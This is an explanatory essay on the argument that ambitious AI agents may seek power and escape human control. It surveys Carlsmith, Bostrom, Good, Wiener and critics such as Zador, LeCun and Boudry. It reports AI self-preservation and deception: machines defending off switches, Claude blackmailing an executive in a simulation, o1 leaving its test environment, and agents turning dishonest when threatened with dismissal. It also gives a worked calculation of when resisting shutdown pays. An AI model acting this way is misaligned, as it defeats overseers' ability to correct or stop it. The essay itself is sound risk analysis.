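# Why giving artificial agents ambition and the means to pursue it is a risk: competition, power-seeking and loss of control

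## The worry and its history

An artificial agent is a computer system that chooses actions over several steps based on the outcomes it expects. AI safety is the study of how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. One of its central arguments is that an agent with far-reaching goals and the money, access and skill to pursue them has reason to gather resources, protect itself and weaken anyone who stands in its way, and that people may then be unable to take back control.

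Suppose a company gives an agent a single instruction, to make the business grow as much as possible over the next ten years. The owners give it a bank account, rented computing power, and permission to sign contracts, hire staff and write software without asking first. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* (x-risk means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects) uses nearly the same case, an advanced system whose sole objective is to increase a company's revenue. The company might profit for a time, but society might suffer later if the system accumulated resources and power with no regard for ethics beyond "laws that are still too expensive to break". The argument that such an instruction would lead to disaster depends on five premises.

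- AMBITION: some agents will have far-reaching goals that are hard to satisfy, as "grow as much as possible for ten years" is.
- POWER: such agents will find power useful and pursue it, since money, computing power and influence all help a company grow.
- RIVALRY: others hold what these agents need or can interfere with them, so the agents have reason to weaken competitors, regulators and even owners who might change the instruction.
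- MEANS: some of these agents will have enough capability, access, money and running time to succeed.
- CONTROL: people will be unable to reverse the result.

An argument with five premises can fail at any of them. The company agent might be satisfied with a modest profit, gain more from honest trade than from a fight, or lack the access to do much damage. Doubts also compound, so someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the whole argument about a 33% chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328).

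Other writers divide the argument into different steps. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used six premises, put a rough probability on each, and arrived at about 5% for an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070. He raised the figure to more than 10% in May 2022, and he describes the estimate as highly unstable. AI Impacts uses three steps and judges the result suggestive but not watertight, partly because so much depends on how many badly motivated systems there are, how far their goals differ from human ones, and how much more capable they are than everyone else. A failed premise would not show that AI is safe, since, as Carlsmith notes, his argument covers only one version of the worry.

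### Agents, goals and expected utility

Carlsmith illustrates agency with a person who wants to travel to New York. She buys a flight, double-checks when it leaves and wakes up early to pack. Each step depends on her understanding of how the world works and what her actions will lead to. A thermostat also switches the heating on at the right moment, but it has no such understanding, so it doesn't meet the definition.

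Suppose the traveller is going to see her sister. Seeing her sister is a final goal, which she pursues for its own sake, while getting the ticket is an instrumental goal, which she pursues because it helps her achieve another goal. If her sister decides to visit her instead, she no longer needs the ticket. The company agent's final goal is growth, and its bank balance is an instrumental goal, at least at first.

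A drive is a standing push towards some state, such as staying in operation, that doesn't depend on having a particular task. Hunger is a familiar example. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro used the word more loosely, for tendencies that advanced AI systems will show unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) objected that "drive" suggests an inner urge that willpower can sometimes resist. He pointed out that most adults file tax returns, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do so. They file because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with nearly everything else they care about.

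Expected utility is the standard way to write down such choices. Each possible outcome gets a number, its utility, for how well it serves the final goal. A plan's expected utility is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome. The company agent, for example, might compare two plans. Opening more shops has a 90% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 10% chance of one worth 0, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Buying the region's only supplier and raising prices for every other customer has a 50% chance of an outcome worth 30 and a 50% chance of one worth 2, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 2 = 16. An agent that maximises expected utility buys the supplier. The calculation leaves out the small firms that go under, because the owners asked only for growth. If the owners had subtracted 10 from both outcomes of the purchase to account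 for that harm, its expected utility would have been 6, and the agent would have opened shops.

The argument does not depend on real agents doing this arithmetic. Carlsmith deliberately avoids relying on utility maximisation. AI Impacts calls a system goal-directed if it systematically chooses actions that make some states of the world more likely than others, and people fit that definition even though they are inconsistent.

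An agent is misaligned when it has goals that its developers or users did not intend and would not want. The agent that buys the supplier is therefore misaligned if its owners would be appalled by the ruin of the small firms. If they would welcome it, the agent shares their aims, and the owners threaten the small firms as well. An agent that misreads a price list has made an error, but it may still have exactly the goal its developers intended.

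### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. On this view, intelligence doesn't guarantee that a machine would recognise growth at any cost as a foolish goal. A highly intelligent system's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve any goal.

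He admits some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long.

The serious dispute is over whether moral knowledge motivates whoever has it. David Hume held that belief alone never motivates and that action also needs a desire. If he was right, a machine could know every moral truth and have no motivation to act on it. Bostrom's case does not depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent might have other standing desires strong enough to override them, or might plan very well while lacking whatever faculty a full grasp of morality requires. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except those that fall on a Tuesday. Even if we call this man irrational,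 he could still be an excellent planner.

The thesis is modest. It concerns which agents are possible without estimating which ones people will build, and it allows for a brilliant machine with harmless goals as much as one with terrible goals. It does mean that people cannot count on a system to acquire good values just by becoming clever enough. Anyone who expects bad goals in practice needs a further reason, such as the difficulty of giving a system a chosen goal.

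### Successors and rebels

Older writing about dangerous machines contains two fears that are easy to confuse. One is that machines will come to want what people want, such as freedom or mastery, and rebel. The other is that machines will keep to the purpose people gave them and pursue it too well.

*Darwin Among the Machines*, one of the earliest texts, fits neither. It was a letter signed "Cellarius", published on 13 June 1863 in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Its writer, Samuel Butler, applied the theory of evolution to machinery and concluded that people were creating their own successors. "Ambition will never torture them", he wrote, and he expected the machines to treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, since they would need human hands to feed, repair and reproduce them. In his account, machines gain supremacy because more people every day spend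 their lives tending them. Butler ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this had already become impossible, then human servitude had begun. The tone is playful, and two years later he wrote to the same newspaper describing machines as extensions of the human body. But the letter reaches the CONTROL premise without AMBITION, POWER or RIVALRY, because people can lose the ability to do without a technology that has no goals.

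Outright rebellion arrives with Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first performed in January 1921, which gave English the word "robot". A factory sells artificial workers. Helena Glory pities them and wishes they were more like human beings, and the factory's head of physiological research secretly changes the formula for a few hundred, enough to lead a worldwide revolt. The robots win easily because they far outnumber people and governments have long used them as soldiers. One of the besieged managers blames the shareholders and their dividends. In the play, the robots' ambition comes from a deliberate change that made them more human, and their means come from customers who bought and armed them for ordinary reasons.

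In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Alan Turing (1951) argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. He added that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*, but he did not explain there why they would take it. In another remark from 1951, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Turing allowed that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but he thought that even then humans should feel greatly humbled as a species.

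### The purpose put into the machine

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wrote about both fears in his article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He compared the intelligent machine to a slave, whose owner wants it to be both clever and obedient. Wiener argued that a slave cannot be completely both, and that many Greek philosophers must in practice have ruled the Romans who owned them. He thought the dominance Butler had foreseen was coming nearer as machines improved.

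Wiener also warned that a machine with no will of its own can do harm by carrying out its instructions literally. In one example, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum production and is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. In W. W. Jacobs's story of the monkey's paw, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. A machine that learns to fight a war by playing war games could win on points at the cost of the country's survival if the rules of the game do not match what the country wants. Wiener concluded that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

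Much of the worry comes from speed. Wiener observed that after 10 to 20 hours of learning, draughts programs could already beat the people who wrote them, using strategies those people had not foreseen. To stop a machine, people need both a switch and the knowledge, in time, that they should use it. They lack that knowledge when the machine works faster than they can understand what it is doing.

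But the bottle factory does not resist its owner, who can turn it off once he notices the problem. In this respect it is like Carlsmith's example of nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. The agents that worry Carlsmith would work against the people trying to clean up. For an assigned purpose to produce a fully dangerous agent, something must connect that purpose to the POWER and RIVALRY premises.

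I. J. Good, a British statistician, came close to that step. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines, which could design still better ones, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". It would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*). The whole safety case depends on that condition, and the passage gives no method for meeting it.

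Good's other papers go further, according to the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which Luke Muehlhauser posted as lukeprog (2012). In 1959 Good wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 he considered the proposal to keep a hand on the power switch. He answered that the machine could recommend its own operators, advise good pay for them, and pick older men who were not worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace the operators with robots, subject its opponents to public ridicule and, if necessary, imprison them. He concluded that people must watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

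In Good's story, a machine defends its off switch, but the story does not explain why a machine with an innocent purpose would do this. Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), which also appears in lukeprog's timeline, gave part of an answer. Its computer worm develops subgoals of survival and acquiring resources, then fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. Omohundro in 2008, and Bostrom after him, turned the idea into a general claim about instrumental goals.

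The philosopher Toby Ord gave a short version of the worry in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020). He considers an agent built to maximise reward, the score that its training process assigns to its behaviour. Being switched off would make high reward harder to get, so the agent has an incentive to avoid it, even without fear, resentment or an urge to survive.

Objections to one fear can therefore miss the other. If machines lack the evolved appetite for dominance that people have, Čapek's revolt becomes much less likely, but Ord's agent is as dangerous as before. The danger from Ord's agent depends on it having a goal that more time and resources would keep advancing. An agent told to raise sales by 2% this month and then stop would gain little from outlasting its owners. The remedies also differ. Designers would try to prevent rebellion by keeping human appetites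 out of the system, but to guard against the over-zealous servant they would have to choose its purpose well or limit how far it pursues that purpose.

Both dangers could also occur in a single machine. Bostrom allows that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motives, and such a mind could also be given a purpose. If a test found no desire for dominance in the company agent, that would be reassuring about rebellion, but it would not show what the agent might do for the sake of growth.

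## Ambition: what makes a goal far-reaching

Ambition is how much an agent values what greater power would let it achieve. An agent whose only job is to keep a shop's shelves full this week has little use for a thousand extra servers or a government minister's support. An agent that has to grow a company as much as possible for ten years could use both.

The definition comes from Carlsmith's essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025). He asks when an AI system would choose to "go rogue", meaning to gain or keep power in harmful ways that nobody intended. Ambition is only part of his answer, which sets out prerequisites of agency, motivation and incentive. The usual worry about rogue systems applies only if all of them are met.

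### Planning, motives and incentives

The agency prerequisites concern planning. A system must be able to search over plans, choose one and carry it out, and this process must be driving its behaviour at the time. A language model, which produces text by predicting it, may write a decent business plan without choosing any sentence for its effect on the world. The system must also follow through, unlike someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and soon gives up. Finally, its search must turn up a plan for gaining power. An honest employee may never have thought of embezzling, and would reject the idea if she did. Carlsmith contrasts her with a sociopath who would find it very profitable to rob his elderly neighbour, who is safe only as long as the idea doesn't occur to him.

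To be motivated to seek power, a system must care, at least a little, about causing some outcome in the world, and care over a long enough period to gain power and then use it.

The remaining condition, on incentives, is that gaining power has to be the better choice overall, given everything the system cares about and its other options. Carlsmith expects developers to build agents that roughly meet the conditions on agency and motivation, because an assistant that can run a company would meet them. He finds the case for the incentive condition much less clear, and he admits that his 2021 report treated it too loosely. Power can be useful for nearly any goal without being worth seeking in every case. $10 million would also be useful for nearly any goal, yet most people who handle their employer's money do not steal it.

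His example is an employee who is deciding whether to hack her company's payment system and take about that sum. She puts her chance of getting away with it at roughly 50%. Four things bear on her choice:

- satisfaction, or how happy she is with her best permitted option, which is to carry on with her job at her present salary;
- ambition, or how much she wants $10 million that she could spend only on the run, in another country and under a new identity;
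- inhibition, or how much she dislikes the lying and stealing it would take;
- aversion to failure, or how much she wants to avoid the outcomes in which the theft goes wrong, which range from a failed hack that nobody notices to arrest.

Ambition therefore depends on what power is available and how it can be gained. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, a 2024 forerunner of the essay, Carlsmith points out that someone who would gladly accept rule over a peaceful kingdom might not want it if they had to bomb it flat to take it. An AI system that needed help from other systems with different goals would probably have to share any power it gained, so success would be worth less to it.

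An inhibition applies to an agent's actions rather than to their results. As Carlsmith explains in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), an agent with a rule against lying doesn't try to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even the number of lies it tells. It may refuse to lie now even if it predicts that being honest will lead it to tell five lies later.

### The choice in numbers

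Carlsmith presents these factors in a diagram, without a formula. In a simplified form, which is not his, an agent seeks power when

p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S

Here p is the agent's estimate of its chance of success, A is its ambition, I is its inhibition, F is its aversion to failure, and S is its satisfaction with the best permitted option. All except p are measured in the same arbitrary units.

Suppose the employee's values are S = 10, A = 100, I = 40 and F = 60. At p = 0.5, the left side is 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 60 = 0. That is less than 10, so she doesn't steal, even though she values the money ten times as much as her ordinary life at work. If the company stops checking its payments and p rises to 0.95, the left side becomes 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 60 = 54, and she steals. With these values, she steals once p exceeds about 0.58.

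A pay rise that lifted S above 54 would again stop her from stealing. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* rests partly on this idea. Raising I, her dislike of theft, from 40 to 90 would also stop her. Carlsmith uses "motivation control" for shaping what an agent cares about and "option control" for shaping what it is able to do. Societies use both against crime when they teach children that theft is wrong and make it difficult.

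Much weaker ambition can be enough if the attempt to gain power cannot fail and nothing along the way puts the agent off. Suppose an agent has A = 15 and S = 10, and success is certain. If I = 10, it holds back, because 15 − 10 = 5, which is less than 10. If I = 0, it acts, because 15 is more than 10. Carlsmith argues that much of the classic writing on AI risk concentrates on the second case. That writing describes a system with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination, and with so many routes to power that it can probably find one compatible with its inhibitions. For weaker systems, every term in the formula matters.

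S may also change as an agent becomes more capable. In a comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Matthew Barnett argued that an AI system could grow rich lawfully by selling its services, and that the advantage of violence over compromise may shrink even as conquest becomes easier. The abilities that move p towards 1 could therefore also move S towards A.

The formula simplifies Carlsmith's framework. Carlsmith assumes only that an agent gives likelier outcomes more weight, not that it strictly multiplies values by probabilities. A thief who fails may also have lied and broken in, and the formula has to count this under F. People sometimes turn down an option because choosing it over the alternative would be greedy, and that judgement about the whole choice doesn't fit neatly into any one term.

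### Breadth, time, satiability and side effects

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, shows what a limited goal might look like. In its example, Mickey Mouse, as the sorcerer's apprentice, orders an enchanted broomstick to fill a cauldron before 1pm. The broomstick's utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by then, and 0 otherwise. The goal covers only one cauldron and only the time until 1pm, and a small effort seems enough to reach the maximum utility.

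If a broomstick's utility function rewards only a full cauldron and has no penalty for flooding the workshop, the broomstick has a reason to keep fetching water even when it is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full, because more water makes it slightly surer. At least four properties affect how ambitious a goal is: its breadth, its time horizon, whether it can be fully satisfied, and how far it allows side effects.

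A goal's breadth is how much of the world it concerns. Painting one car pink takes some paint and a few hours, whereas painting all cars pink requires access to every car and either every owner's consent or a way to act without it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, asked how to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine whose abilities are at least roughly as broad as a human's) that could paint all cars pink without going on to fill everything within its reach with pink cars.

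A long time horizon matters because gaining and using power takes time. Carlsmith sets no fixed threshold, since a faster agent needs less time. By default, he has in mind agents that pursue real-world objectives over more than a month. He sees no strong commercial case for systems that plan over an unlimited future. Customers may want help with a retirement portfolio, but they don't typically ask for as much money as possible over all time.

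A goal is satiable if a modest amount of resources meets it almost completely. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives the example of oxygen. A diver with faulty equipment will fight to reach the surface, but someone with enough air doesn't keep a growing stockpile of it. An agent with a satiable goal has little to gain from power. If its permitted budget already gives it 99 out of a possible 100, then S = 99 and A = 100. Even with no inhibitions, and with F = 60 as before, it would act only if its chance of success were better than 99.4%.

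Some goals require a limited amount of resources, but the limit is still high enough to be disastrous. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that for a system whose goal required only a few solar systems' worth of resources, Earth would be the most straightforward place to start gathering materials.

An agent tolerates side effects when its goal gives them no weight. Large plans usually change much besides their target, so an agent that dislikes such changes has less use for power. Arbital's *Limited AGI* makes this point about an impact penalty, which deducts utility for changing the world too much. If the penalty worked, the system would not want to carry out larger-scale plans. In Carlsmith's terms, an agent is less ambitious if it dislikes the changed world and more inhibited if it dislikes the acts needed to change it.

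### From a thermostat to a company

These properties separate four familiar cases.

| System | What its goal concerns | Time horizon | When more resources stop helping | Ambition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | One room | The present moment | At the set temperature | None, since it does not plan |
| Chess engine | One board | One game | Once a win is certain | None beyond the board |
| Agent with a ten-minute coding task | A few files | Ten minutes | When the program works | Very low |
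| Agent running a company for five years | Customers, suppliers, rivals and regulators | Five years | Possibly never | High, if it must maximise growth |

The chess engine is a harder case than the thermostat because it searches over plans and chooses among them by their results. It would also play better with more computing power. But an ordinary engine's model of the world contains only positions and moves, so its search never produces a plan to acquire more computers.

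The coding task is Carlsmith's own example. Hacking into extra computers might help the agent in principle, but it may not have time to do so in ten minutes. It could still gain a smaller amount of power within seconds, for example by using an administrator's password it finds in one of its files. The low rating also assumes that the agent cares only about the task. An agent with a long-term goal of its own could have reason to seek power even during a ten-minute job.

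In the company example, a lot depends on how the owners phrase the instruction. An agent told to "stay solvent and pay us a steady dividend" can reach a point where it has done well enough, but one told to "grow as much as possible" cannot. If the agent really stops caring when the five years end, neither goal gives it a reason to hold on to power in the sixth. During the five years, the owners will want it to pursue some kinds of power, such as market share and good terms from suppliers. Carlsmith notes that an AI system running a company cannot be averse to every kind of power-seeking, only to the kinds its owners did not intend.

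### Intelligence, autonomy, persistence and desire

More intelligence tends to raise p, though not necessarily A, and it helps an agent find routes that its inhibitions don't block. A more intelligent agent may therefore pursue an ambition that a less intelligent agent with identical values would not.

Autonomy is how much an agent does without asking anyone. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes two kinds of system. One follows a series of limited orders from people. The other, which Bostrom calls a "Sovereign", acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals in the world. A Sovereign is both autonomous and ambitious, but an agent can be one without the other. A space probe may operate for years too far away to receive quick instructions, though its only aim is to photograph a planet. A political adviser whose employer approves every step has very little autonomy but may still hope to remake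 the country.

Persistence is how much effort an agent puts in before it gives up. A programmer who stays up all night over one bug is persistent, but she may want nothing more than a working program. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about the opposite combination, an agent that avoids effort but has far-reaching goals. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they describe asking people who claim to have no vast ambitions whether they would wipe out malaria if a friendly, truthful genie offered to do it. They conclude that lazy people may not be easy to satisfy, since many would change the world if it took no effort. A lazy machine might also build a harder-working one to do its job. In *Can we just make it lazy?* they add that such a system could remove its own laziness if doing so took little enough effort.

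An agent can be ambitious in this sense without consciously desiring greatness, just as Ord's reward-maximising agent would avoid being switched off without fearing it. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, also from the book's supplement, distinguishes between people's enjoyment of curiosity and the impulse to investigate, which a machine could have without the enjoyment.

### One insatiable preference

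Yudkowsky and Soares think an advanced AI system would probably not be satisfied enough to leave people alone. A person can get enough oxygen, but if she also has an insatiable wish to improve the world, she will still have a use for more resources. Similarly, they argue, a system with a great many preferences would be insatiable overall if just one of them could never be fully satisfied. If each of 50 preferences independently had a 5% chance of being insatiable, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of them was.

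They add that a goal can be endless simply because the system is never certain it has succeeded. A system that cares only about painting one car red could spend extra energy making sure the car is red, and build defences to stop anyone from ever painting it blue.

Carlsmith makes two objections. First, AI systems may not have such a large mixture of preferences. A system that cares only about its own version of reward, for instance, has a single goal, which might or might not be insatiable. Second, even if one preference makes world domination attractive in itself, the system's inhibitions and aversion to failure may together outweigh the attraction.

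Carlsmith's second objection is sound, and the formula can illustrate it. Suppose an agent's satiable preferences are worth 10 to it whether or not it seizes power, and its one insatiable preference would add 5 if it did. This is the earlier agent with S = 10 and A = 15. When success is certain, it seizes power only if the extra 5 exceeds its inhibition, I, so an inhibition of 10 would stop it even though its preferences as a whole are insatiable.

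A bigger prize might change the result, depending on how fast the insatiable preference grows:

- If it grows in proportion to resources, a prize ten times as large adds 50, which beats even an inhibition of 40.
- If it adds 5 for every tenfold increase in resources, the agent would need more than a hundred million times its present resources to beat the same inhibition.
- If it always favours more but can never add more than 5 in total, no prize is large enough.

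The red car is an example of the last case, because certainty can't rise above 100%. Carlsmith's 2024 essay gives another, taken from Bostrom, in which an AI system has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to keep checking that it has. Suppose the system is already 99.9% sure of its paperclip, and ruling the world would make it 99.9999% sure. Carlsmith asks what happens if the takeover also has a 1% chance of getting the system shut down and its paperclip destroyed. The takeover would then lower its chance of having a paperclip to about 99%, so the system would do better not to attempt it.

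An insatiable preference also has to compete with more immediate ones. Carlsmith imagines a system that wants paperclips in the long run and staples in the next five minutes, and suggests that it might concentrate on the staples.

Strong inhibitions also have weaknesses. Carlsmith thinks absolute prohibitions are probably a bad idea, since a system that put infinite weight on never lying could become obsessed with avoiding the slightest chance of a lie. But if the weight is finite, a large enough prize may outweigh it. The system may also look for a route to power that its rules don't cover, which researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. An agent that refuses to lie might find a way to take control without saying anything it counts as a lie. If none of its other rules applies to that route, then I = 0, and the extra 5 is enough.

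The sum argument therefore works best for agents that lose almost nothing by taking power. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligent systems to be in roughly that position. Their case doesn't rest only on the sum, which *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* describes as a simplification of a reason that is harder to convey. They believe that a mind that pushes the world in some direction has a simpler and more stable structure than one that pushes a little, stops, and avoids building anything that would push harder. This is a prediction about which kinds of mind training will produce, so adding up preferences can't confirm or refute it.

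## Whether ambition comes with intelligence or has to be put in

The best-known objection to the AMBITION premise is that the drives to survive and dominate come from evolution, and machines did not evolve. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued this in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, but the goal has to come from elsewhere. Intelligence, like horns, can help an animal survive without giving it an urge to dominate. Animals have both intelligence and a survival instinct because natural selection favoured both, whereas AI systems had no need to evolve the instinct.

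Zador and LeCun also compare the sexes in Asian elephants. The females live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Both sexes belong to the same highly intelligent species, so intelligence alone can't explain the difference.

The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly calls it a fallacy to think that intelligence implies a will to power, since the two traits just happen to occur together in humans, in a passage excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* The introduction to his *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his complaint that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

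Jeff Hawkins, who devotes a chapter of *A Thousand Brains* to the existential risks of machine intelligence, bases his version of the argument on the structure of the brain. In an exchange with the writer Sam Harris, described in Datadoodle's *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, Hawkins argued that machines will receive only a counterpart of the neocortex, the thin outer layer that builds models of the world, and will lack the older parts of the brain that produce the fear of death and the desire for food and sex. He accepted that there would be risks, though not existential ones. But a model of the world does nothing by itself. A system that books hotels also needs some way of choosing between them, so its builders have to add a goal even if they leave out the fear of death.

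The philosopher Maarten Boudry gave a longer version in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* (2026), which also appeared on Human Progress. HAL is the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills crew members who plan to disconnect it. Boudry thinks people expect machines to behave this way because, until recently, natural selection had produced every goal-directed agent they knew. An animal tries to stay alive in almost any situation, whereas a chess program's goal covers only one game, and no chess engine resists being switched off when it is about to deliver checkmate. In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), he argues that "goal" has two quite different meanings here, and that fears of AI domination depend on confusing them.

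Zador and LeCun's claim that intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it" is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but they disagree with him about which goals machines will have in practice. The AMBITION premise would fail if evolution were the only source of ambition, but machines could acquire ambition in at least four other ways.

### Goals that people assign

The simplest way for a machine to become ambitious is for someone to give it an ambitious goal. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen explains why people would at least want agents. He was answering Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps, which finds and displays the best route but lets the driver decide whether to take it. An agent also carries out the action it chooses.

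Gwern's first argument is economic. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system needs for each decision, even an infinitely fast computer can only double the system's speed. The faster the machine gets, the more speed is lost by keeping the person. Suppose an AI system takes five minutes to draft a contract and a lawyer takes five more to check it. If the system cuts its drafting time to five seconds, the lawyer's check takes up 98% of the total, and a rival who does without her can work 61 times as fast. Her checks may also stop improving the work much. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, human players at first improved on the computer's choices, but from around 2007 their mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games.

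His second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. It can also behave exactly like a tool by only answering questions, so it should never do worse than one, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Language models are a partial counterexample, since they get much of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, but developers have since turned them into agents.

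Anthropic and OpenAI both offer coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, that plan and carry out long, multi-step tasks. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cite a group of Anthropic's agents that wrote a 100,000-line C compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, with little human guidance. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task they can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement says in *Aren't AIs just tools?* that AI companies are making their systems more agentic because their users want it.

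All this is good evidence for agency and for long tasks, but weaker evidence for ambition. Writing a compiler is a large job with an end, and an agent that cared only about finishing it would have little use for power afterwards. Qu and colleagues observe that users can now give an agent an instruction as broad as "make money" and leave it to work out the details. This is more relevant to ambition because making money has no natural end. Some users have tried such instructions with OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, in trading and freelance work.

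Pinker would answer that a system that made paperclips while oblivious to every other goal would be "artificially stupid", and that a technologically sophisticated society would never invent it and put it in charge. But an agent can know about other goals and still do harm. The company agent from the first section, for example, could buy the supplier knowing that this would ruin small firms.

Boudry's more practical answer is for developers to make every goal conditional and time-limited, so that an agent pursues it only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. This is good advice, but developers and customers may not follow it. Boudry also suggests a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the agent's reward to zero, but this can still leave the agent a reason to resist. Suppose it has earned nothing so far and expects 100 for finishing its job. It gets 0 if it accepts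 shutdown or is caught resisting, and 100 if it resists unnoticed. With a 1% chance of escaping notice, resisting is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is better than nothing. If the agent received 10 for stopping when told, it would gain by resisting only if its chance of escaping notice were above 10%.

### Goals that training produces

Even a carefully limited instruction may not become the agent's goal. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training systems on harder and harder problems, and keeping the versions that succeed, will tend to produce systems that don't give up. An AI system might cure Alzheimer's disease with a few simple drug discoveries, but they doubt that one could cure ageing without planning its own experiments and continuing after many of them failed.

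A drive can be useful in training without matching the purpose of the training. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, partly through separate desires for hot meals, sharp axes and popular friends. For a long time, those desires led to more descendants. Then people became clever enough to invent birth control, and could satisfy many of their desires without having children.

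Zador and LeCun use evolution to explain human drives, but it can also be used against their argument, because it selected for one thing and produced minds that wanted others. Suppose a developer trains an agent on simulated shops and scores it by the money in the bank at the end of each year. The agent might learn to value a growing bank balance. If a charity later asked it to spend a fund on malaria nets, it might find reasons to keep the money.

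Boudry replies by quoting the researcher Eric Drexler, who argues that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" rather than on whole systems trying to survive. Boudry compares developers to dog breeders, who produced tame animals for thousands of years without understanding genetics. On this view, it doesn't matter much that developers can't see inside their systems, as long as they select the behaviour they like. (Whether competition between AI systems could undo this is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

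The analogy with evolution is weakest on time horizons. A prehistoric person's drives had to serve her for decades. If a training task ends after an hour, an agent gets no credit for anything it gains the week after, so training gives it no direct reason to plan that far ahead. This protection weakens as training tasks get longer, and it could fail if an agent learned a goal without learning that the goal was supposed to end.

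Yudkowsky and Soares offer one example of persistence, from OpenAI's o1, which its developers trained to solve puzzles in general. During a hacking exercise, o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. It was still working to complete the exercise, so the episode isn't evidence of ambition.

### Characters that models imitate

Language models learn from text that people wrote, much of it about ambitious people, and some of it stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. Gwern thought the risk of a tool containing dangerous plans was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents just by predicting text. A model that can continue a story about a ruthless executive can also write the executive's next email, and can send it if it has access to an email account.

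Boudry accepts that models imitate but denies that this reveals a real drive. He discusses a simulation in which Claude, playing an email assistant at a fictional company, blackmailed an executive who planned to replace it. He thinks the set-up was so heavy-handed that any other result would have been surprising. He quotes Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who regards such behaviour as role-play that depends on context. On this view, a model will write like a rogue AI in a story about one, just as it will write like a lover in a romance.

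Two experiments fit this account. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten models chose harmful memes an average of 14.83 percentage points more often when their economic survival was at stake. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), a financial agent handled its work properly in normal conditions but behaved dishonestly when it faced dismissal if the company kept losing money. A lasting desire for power should also appear without the threat, though it might be weaker or better hidden.

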